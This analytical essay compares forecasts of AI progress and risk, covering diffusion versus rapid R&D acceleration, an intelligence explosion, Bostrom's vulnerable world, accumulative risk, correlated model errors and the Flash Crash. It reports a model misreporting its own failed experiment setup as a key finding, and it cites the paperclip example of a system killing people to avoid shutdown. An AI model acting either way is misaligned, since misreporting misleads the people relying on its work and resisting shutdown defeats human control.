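Narayanan distinguishes four achievements that people often treat as if they came together: AI that builds its own successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks none of them implies any other. An AI system could "build its successor" by trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that worked, which would be far less impressive than replacing the worldwide community of AI researchers. Superintelligence would not remove the need for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

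Narayanan's most useful evidence is that, in tests of models released over roughly 24 months, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70 percent accuracy always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, a company can hand those tasks over, but if the agent fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten, somebody has to check everything.

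Narayanan's framework makes an exception for a discontinuity, but the AI Futures Project expects a very steep curve without one, so the framework could fail even if the exception never applied. Narayanan would have to say how fast is too fast. He and Kapoor made a more testable concession in a 2025 footnote, where they wrote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

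### AI research inside the laboratories

The most detailed evidence on that point comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR's main result is that the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI's help with research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide range for the speed-up, about 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

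Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to explain a doubling. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for other uncertainties. Software progress also has two inputs, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If they are equally important, then

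software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling progress with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same formula, a tenfold speed-up in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. If software and computing power had contributed equally before the acceleration, doubling the pace again would take more than five times as much labour as now, even if discoveries did not get harder. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much it costs Anthropic to add AI labour and on whether the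 formula is roughly right.

Evidence also suggests that AI performs much worse on ordinary research tasks than the forecasts imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

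The laboratories have adopted AI very quickly, as the AI Futures Project expected. That confirms its claim about who would adopt AI first, but not its claim that research would then accelerate out of control.

### Tests of ability and tests of work

METR's time horizon mainly measures how well AI does software tasks with checkable answers. Its upward trend seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

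Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor is not always equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Current horizons are far longer than 30 minutes, so this easy range probably does not explain how quickly they have grown recently.

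The bigger question is how closely these tasks resemble real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. By January 2026, METR (2026) was trying to raise the upper limit of its measurements, and the November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and these results did not surprise Kapoor.

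In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models regular tasks from the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The researchers count that as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

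In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that benchmarks are a poor guide to practical usefulness. But if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks, which casts doubt on the expectation that the gap will last for decades.

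Epoch also removed one task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate making such charts in their daily work. They did not take forty years to adopt the technology, but they are AI specialists, and a bad chart is easy to spot and does little harm.

### Users and productivity

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, and many people took this as proof that AI was spreading at record speed. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". They argued that the growth in those two months came mostly from curious early users, and that a year later the total had apparently reached only 200 million. They do think AI adoption *feels* faster than the adoption of earlier technologies, because a new AI feature can reach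 everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use it. People adopted the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections improved.

Growth did not level off. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. That total counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as a programmer who works with an agent all day. It therefore measures how many people have used AI at all, and is almost no guide to how much they have changed their work.

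Productivity statistics come closer to measuring that change, but they also reflect everything else that affects the economy. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Total output grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). Spending on data centres adds to total output even before the centres help anyone work more efficiently.

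These figures fit the diffusion argument well and show no sudden economic transformation. But the AI Futures Project did not predict one for 2026. Its members agreed in the joint essay that AI would spread fairly gradually until strong AGI, so an ordinary year for productivity is no evidence against their view.

### What would separate the two views

Measuring how long organisations take to let AI work unsupervised, once it meets their own standard, would help show which camp is right. Additional perfect benchmark scores would add little, because both camps expect them. If law firms and hospitals allowed unsupervised work within months, the claim that organisations change slowly would be hard to defend. If they still refused after several years of reliable performance, the AI Futures Project would have to explain why the boldest adopters had not forced them to follow.

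If the pace of progress inside Anthropic doubled again without computing power for experiments growing any faster, that would suggest that better AI can overcome the limits on research. If the pace stayed about the same for several years while the models kept improving, those limits would look much stronger.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. That prediction is already close to being tested. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of the forecasting platform Metaculus reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on a broader set of questions. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. If bots took a clear and lasting lead on geopolitical questions,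 that would count against the prediction, but it would not show that hospitals or factories can change faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor would find it hardest to explain several years of productivity growth far above the historical range, but that evidence would come only after much of the change had happened. The earliest evidence would probably come from inside the AI companies, and Anthropic has redacted much of what METR found there.

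## When one AI system produces many new technologies

If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, most people may never use the resulting system directly, but they may take a drug it designed or drive a car with a battery it improved. A government that expected many incremental AI technologies and one that expected a single transformative system could then both be right, because the system would produce the technologies. Each invention would still spread at its own pace and have its own dangers.

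Some AI systems already do this on a small scale. A single program, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) uses one AI platform to find drug targets and design the molecules. By July 2026 the platform had yielded 31 candidate drugs, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials. One candidate may turn out to damage the liver while another sells for decades, even though both came from the same platform.

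### A century of invention in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon by mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

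Even if AI made technology advance ten times as fast, people would not think or negotiate that much faster, so the same history would not simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their forecast uses a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

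Here S is research effort, A is the level technology has already reached, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling research effort therefore speeds up progress by only about 68 percent. They set β at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For progress to stay at ten times its normal speed, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 percent a year. After ten years, it is about 620 times its level before the jump.

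The increase is far larger in the paper's cautious scenario. In the decade after AI matches human research effort, the computing power for running AI models grows a thousandfold and software becomes ten thousand times as efficient, even though training runs stop growing. Together, these gains multiply AI research effort by ten million, which the paper's model converts into more than 300 years of progress.

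Research also needs equipment and experiments that nobody can rush, which limits how much AI labour can speed it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, partly because so much AI labour could design much better experiments. They are less confident in a footnote, where they try a model in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. In that model, ten million times the effort raises the growth rate only about 13-fold, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and they admit that their case "no longer seems clear".

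They also point out that average progress can be fast even if some fields are slow. There could be a century's worth of development with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology advanced fast enough. This is a fair point about averages, but it makes the forecast less useful to a government, which needs to know which inventions are coming. Many mathematical results could arrive while most cures were still in trials.

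An AI system could obey its owners perfectly and still invent a new weapon for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper partly to dispute the view that everything depends on whether AI does what people want.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

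In Bostrom's best-known example, "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that governments can guard most of the supply. Scientists could not have known which kind of world they lived in until they had done the research.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or one another from doing terrible things, and at least a few people want to do them. Whether an invention is a black ball therefore depends partly on the state of the world. Devastation can fall well short of extinction, since Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 percent of the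 world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

A simple formula shows how the danger grows with the number of draws. If each major invention has a probability q of being black, the chance that n inventions include at least one black ball is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 0.1 percent, a figure used only for illustration because nobody can measure the real one. With 50 major inventions in a decade, the chance of a black ball is about 5 percent. If AI raises the number of inventions to 500, the chance is about 39 percent.

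But a society that kept to 50 inventions a decade would also reach 500 after a century, and its chance of having drawn a black ball by then would be the same 39 percent. Under this formula, a set of inventions is more dangerous when it arrives quickly only if the speed raises q.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The formula assumes that the draws are independent and q is constant, and it leaves out inventions that protect people. Changing any of these assumptions can alter the result a great deal, as these illustrative figures show.

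| Assumption | 50 inventions | 500 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| q is 0.1%, draws are independent | 5% | 39% |
| Inventions come in families of ten, all black or all harmless | 0.5% | 5% |
| Even odds that q is 0 or 0.2% | 5% | 32% |
| q is 0.2% | 10% | 63% |
| Protective inventions neutralise nine in ten black balls | 0.5% | 5% |

Real inventions come in families. One insight about viruses might lead to ten laboratory techniques, and if the first is safe, the rest may well be too. For a given average q, this clustering makes it less likely that there is any black ball. Combinations raise the risk, because two inventions that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. Fifty inventions form 1,225 pairs, while 500 form 124,750. If one pair in a million were black, the risk from pairs alone would rise from about 0.1 percent to about 12 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems that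 do research to be experts in many fields at once, which could make them unusually good at finding such pairs.

If the pace of invention rose tenfold, q would probably rise too, though nobody knows by how much. An invention that a prepared society could survive might devastate one that had no time to prepare. This seems to be the best reason to fear compressed invention, and the thought experiment about being awake for a hundred minutes a day is meant to illustrate it.

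Protective inventions could cancel the whole increase in risk. If AI produced ten times as many inventions, but also defences that neutralised nine in ten of the black balls, the risk would return to about 5 percent. But a defence protects people only once they have adopted it, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that adoption is often the slow part.

### A drug that has to pass a regulator

Rentosertib is Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. AI identified the protein the drug blocks and designed the molecule. Going from the protein to a candidate ready for further testing took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The industry usually needs three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery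 loop*.

After that stage AI saves much less time. Insilico Medicine's chief executive told reporters, "You're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). In September 2026 Insilico gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The trial will follow 320 patients for a year each, and Insilico hopes for results by December 2029 and approval by September 2030. The company identified the target at the end of 2019, so getting from target to approval would take almost eleven years. If AI had done its 18 months of work in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about a year and a half sooner.

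The waiting produces information that nobody could get otherwise. In an earlier trial, 71 patients in four groups took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. There were also rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

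The urn formula also shows why the next trial has to be bigger. About 53 patients took the drug in the earlier trial, so a side effect that affects one person in a hundred had only about a 41 percent chance of appearing even once. If half of the 320 new patients take the drug, the chance rises to about 80 percent.

A company that passes one check must still pass the next. *Insilico Medicine Secures Chinese Clinical Clearance for AI-Discovered Rentosertib Inhalation* reports that even an inhaled version of rentosertib needed its own clearance from China's drug regulator.

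### A discovery that needed nobody's approval

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, and the companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. Experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In Bostrom's terms, the discovery is a grey ball, meaning that it is moderately harmful or a mixed blessing.

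In a statement published by the National Security Agency, three US agencies traced the danger to frontier models' general ability to solve hard mathematical problems. There was no code-breaking product for a company to submit for approval. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

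The NSA's role is less clear. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that, according to the New York Times, the agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) recounts that the NSA then disputed reports of a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration requested a pause, and adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, "like a secret regulatory regime". The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. The government may therefore already be controlling which models are released, though in secret. But controls on release would have come too late to prevent these discoveries, because the models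 were still unreleased when researchers found the weaknesses.

*Post-quantum* cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand quantum computers, was already available and does not share the weaknesses, but many organisations have yet to switch to it. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to speed up. A hospital or a small bank will probably take longer. New encryption also cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already copied.

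AI may also weaken the protection. Earlier the same week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. If the same system keeps producing both defences and ways around them, the table's assumption that nine in ten black balls stay neutralised looks optimistic.

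The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies' experience supports this, since two laboratories found weaknesses separately and secrecy at one would not have stopped the other. Restraint could still delay adversaries by some months, which would matter a lot to an organisation halfway through replacing its encryption.

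### Checking the source and checking the product

A drug regulator has advantages that nobody had in the cryptography case. A pill needs a factory and usually a doctor to prescribe it, and the company that wants to sell it has to apply for permission. A method for breaking codes fits in a text file, and a thief would have no reason to seek approval before using it. Product checks are weakest when an invention needs no scarce material and few helpers, the same conditions that would make easy nukes so dangerous.

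Oversight of the AI system could catch some of what product checks miss. Inspectors inside a laboratory could learn that a model was good at breaking codes before anyone built a tool with it. They could also see discoveries that the company never published. They might notice that several customers had each requested a harmless-looking part of the same dangerous design. A regulator who saw only one part would have no reason to worry. Inspectors would also know whether the system was producing 50 major inventions or 500. A single change to the model could block a family of dangerous inventions.

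But no inspection of Insilico's platform could have established how often rentosertib harms the liver, because nobody knew until patients took it. Inspecting an AI system would likewise not reveal that a battery it designed catches fire only after three winters. A danger that inspectors overlook when they test the system could also pass unnoticed in every invention it makes, whereas separate product regulators might make different mistakes.

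Product regulators would instead struggle with volume. If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, somebody would have to run ten times as many trials, or regulators would have to accept weaker evidence or leave good drugs in a queue. Patients with a disease that kills in two to four years could die waiting. Better AI could help choose which drugs to test first, but regulators would still not know the results until the trials were run.

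Checking every use of the most dangerous inventions could mean watching everybody. A reader's reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, stresses that Bostrom's claim about this is narrow. He considers mass surveillance necessary if, for instance, a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions, and thinks the general case for surveillance is only as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. Watching a few laboratories would intrude on far fewer people, but it works only while there are few of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to frontier AI, so that nobody can use it to seize power. Access through a company's own computers would let the company monitor requests, but an open-weight model would create many more places where someone could develop a civilization-destroying technology without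 an inspector knowing.

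## Sudden catastrophe and accumulated harm

People usually imagine AI destroying civilisation suddenly and permanently, when someone uses a new weapon or a superintelligent system stops obeying. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower route to the same result. Many AI systems each do limited harm, and together they leave society too weak to survive a shock that it could once have absorbed. If Kasirzadeh is right, a government that expects only incremental AI technologies still can't ignore existential risk, because this route doesn't require a transformative system.

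### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

According to the *decisive hypothesis*, existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of "abrupt large-scale events" that wipe out humanity or "cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential". According to the *accumulative hypothesis*, existential risks from AI result from many smaller disruptions that build up and gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

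Kasirzadeh finds the decisive hypothesis in the work of Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive moment. The accumulative hypothesis is closer to the way people think about climate change, in which no single emission matters much. The idea of a slow catastrophe goes back at least to 2002, when Bostrom included a slow erosion of human values in a list of existential risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which points this out, argues that people could lose their influence without any collapse.

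The standard example of a decisive catastrophe is a superintelligent system instructed to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if it hated no one, it might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips.

Kasirzadeh compares the two hypotheses in three respects, including the source of the disturbance. The paperclip catastrophe starts with a single superintelligence, while an accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems, some of them quite ordinary, that each cause a local disruption.

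Harm also spreads differently in the two cases. A superintelligence can reach almost everything, from factories to power grids, because the modern world is densely connected. An ordinary AI system mostly affects the institutions around it, and the harm spreads further only where those institutions are linked to others.

The catastrophes also develop differently. The paperclip maker acquires computing power, uses it to acquire more, and becomes harder to stop at every step. In an accumulative catastrophe, separate disruptions make one another worse over a long period. Society may partly recover several times, but it is a little more fragile after each recovery, until it can no longer correct itself.

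### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected household devices are everywhere. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into smart refrigerators and mirrors to steal identities, and use networks of hacked devices to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is real.

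Democratic governments now watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian ones do, and people trust them less. Many people keep their opinions to themselves because they assume someone is monitoring them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

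Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to cooperate in restoring order. Previously minor errors in AI systems grow worse in the confusion and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

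The trigger is a weakness in this scenario. Kasirzadeh argues generally that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but an attack that blacks out three continents is not modest, and it could be catastrophic even in a society with full employment and no fake videos. The scenario supports the accumulative hypothesis only if a healthier society would have survived the same attack. That seems plausible, since people who trust their government and neighbours are more likely to share food and follow instructions, but the scenario doesn't show how much difference this would make.

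Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that Kasirzadeh models only the feedback that makes matters worse. People tend to resist technologies that threaten them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. The European Union's stronger worker protections might also let it absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere, so the damage might not build up everywhere at once.

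This criticism is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe includes temporary recoveries, but nobody in the scenario causes them. Yet Jedlička does not conclude that resistance would make the world safe, because it could develop into a serious conflict between people who depend on AI for a living and people who have lost their living to it. That conflict might begin before the technology had done much damage.

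### Could a collapsed society recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the world is now much more interconnected. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

This is a good reason to think that a collapse could spread around the world, but not that it would be permanent. The pandemic is an example of recovery. Most economies were growing again within two years, and the same connections that had spread the virus helped to distribute vaccines.

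The accumulative hypothesis needs an argument that the harm would be permanent, whereas an extinction scenario does not, because an extinct species cannot rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that people would fail to adapt afterwards, especially as they live in scattered places and very different circumstances. Recovery would not require restoring today's institutions, only preserving or rebuilding enough for a viable human future.

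Archaeology provides some evidence about recovery. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) compared 16 regions over a total span of 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to each region's population over time, and identified 154 downturns, periods when the population was well below its expected trend. The median downturn lasted 98 years. The estimated population fell by more than half in only about a third of the downturns. Most downturns ended with the population still below its starting level, but in 40 percent it had regained at least 90 percent of that level.

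They also found that populations with more frequent downturns were better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. If that held for AI, a series of small disruptions might strengthen society instead of weakening it. However, part of the association may be arithmetic, because frequent downturns have less time to become deep. AI might also damage what people need to learn from a disruption, such as reliable news and trust in experts.

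Prehistoric recovery is an imperfect guide to what would follow a global collapse. People from the next valley could resettle an empty one, but a global collapse would leave no unaffected region to send help. Billions of people also now depend on electricity, fertiliser and long supply chains, which hunter-gatherers and early farmers did not need.

Research on the collapse of states gives more support to Kasirzadeh. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied premodern states using a method for measuring how the risk of death changes with age in humans. The study covered 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who worked on the study, explained that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect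 depends on the state's internal condition. That is very close to the accumulative hypothesis, except that the people usually survived the collapse of their state, and others usually took over and governed the land.

Writers who have considered a modern collapse tend to expect a recovery, though perhaps a slow one. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, concluded that survivors could industrialise again, but that scarce resources and lost skills might delay them considerably. Its listing is now labelled "outdated research". Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on the question, commented on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* that a collapse was unlikely to be permanent or to lead to extinction. These judgements deserve only moderate confidence because no such collapse has ever happened.

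Permanence therefore seems to be the weakest premise of the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that may not be existential, and the evidence supports that version much better. The wars at the end of the MISTER scenario may be the strongest case for permanence. If a weakened world fought a nuclear war or released one of those pathogens, the permanent damage would come from a decisive event that the accumulated harms had made more likely.

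### A thousand small risks and one large one

Suppose one society has a thousand independent AI systems, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing one unit of harm, and another has a single system with the same chance of causing 1,000 units. The expected harm, or the average over many years, is 0.1 units a year in both.

| | A thousand independent systems | One large system |
|---|---|---|
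| Expected harm per year | 0.1 units | 0.1 units |
| Chance of any failure in a year | About 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of any failure in a century | Over 99.99% | About 1% |
| Harm from the first failure | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
| Chance of 1,000 units of harm in one year | Practically zero | 0.01% |

Suffering 1,000 units of harm at once may be much worse than suffering them separately. Patients can go to another hospital when one hospital's computers fail, but not when every hospital's computers fail on the same day. A cost-benefit analysis that looked only at expected harm would still treat the two societies as equally safe.

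The society with many small systems also has more opportunity to learn from failure. Suppose that after the first failure, engineers find the cause and reduce the remaining risk by 90 percent. With a thousand small systems, the first failure comes after about ten years on average, and the expected harm over a century falls from 10 units to about 2. With one large system, the expected harm stays close to 10, because the first failure does 1,000 units of damage before engineers can learn from it. They might learn something earlier from tests and near misses, but they would have to look for them.

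A shared component can remove the advantage of having many systems. If all thousand systems contain the same component, and that component has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of failing everywhere at once, they are as dangerous as the single system.

It is more worrying if the shared component accounts for only a tenth of each system's risk. The expected harm is still 0.1 units a year. Over a century, an official who counted failures would expect about nine small ones instead of ten, and would probably not notice the difference. But each year there would also be a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000 units at once. Fixing the separate faults would not reduce that chance either. If engineers eliminated 90 percent of them, the shared component would account for more than half of the remaining expected harm, even if it had never failed.

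### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies should make a shared failure less likely if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using three datasets. The largest contained answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second contained answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. In the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs.

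The researchers measured how often two models that had both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. In the set of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In the set of 349, it happened 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent by chance.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. The wrong answers of more accurate models also matched more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

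Some of this agreement is probably harmless, because one wrong answer can be more tempting than the others, and two strangers might both choose it. Agreement on an exam question also does not imply that two models would fail on the same day. But the results undermine the assumption that a different supplier provides an independent check. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

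They also simulated a job market to see how shared judgements would affect applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the employers used the same model, the figure would be 75 percent, because they would all interview the same people.

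Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Shared models also had benefits. In a simulation where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs liked them better when all employers used the same model, because the top-rated applicants could choose among several offers. Employers hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models' ratings matched each other more than those of randomly selected models did. Each employer therefore has a good reason to choose a model that makes employers' mistakes more alike.

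### The Flash Crash

Automated systems can also fail together because they react to one another. On 6 May 2010, investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers were having trouble finding buyers. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, describes in *Crash Cart* (2010) how one firm then used a trading program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over 4 billion dollars. Traders who profit from price differences spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Chilton concludes that no single culprit caused it.

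According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell, each minute, 9 percent as many contracts as the market had traded in the minute before. It did not take the price into account, so it kept selling during a plunge that might have made a human trader stop. Heavy trading made it sell faster, even though much of that trading was a reaction to the crash.

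Share indices already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 or 6 percent in minutes, then rebounded almost as fast, according to the official findings that TraderPlanet quotes. The disruption affected more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the official report did not recommend any specific way to prevent another crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, had already approved circuit breakers in June 2010. These paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes. Circuit breakers are useful because they can act before anyone has worked out which program is at fault, and they give people time to decide whether the prices make sense.

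The crash supports part of the accumulative hypothesis. A sale that a calm market might have absorbed caused chaos in a strained one, and the harm spread through connections between ordinary programs. The crash also shows that a system can recover quickly and that a failure with limited damage can lead to better safeguards. A stock exchange can stop for five minutes without much harm, but that safeguard would not work for systems that must run continuously, such as an intensive care unit.

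### How resilience can run down unnoticed

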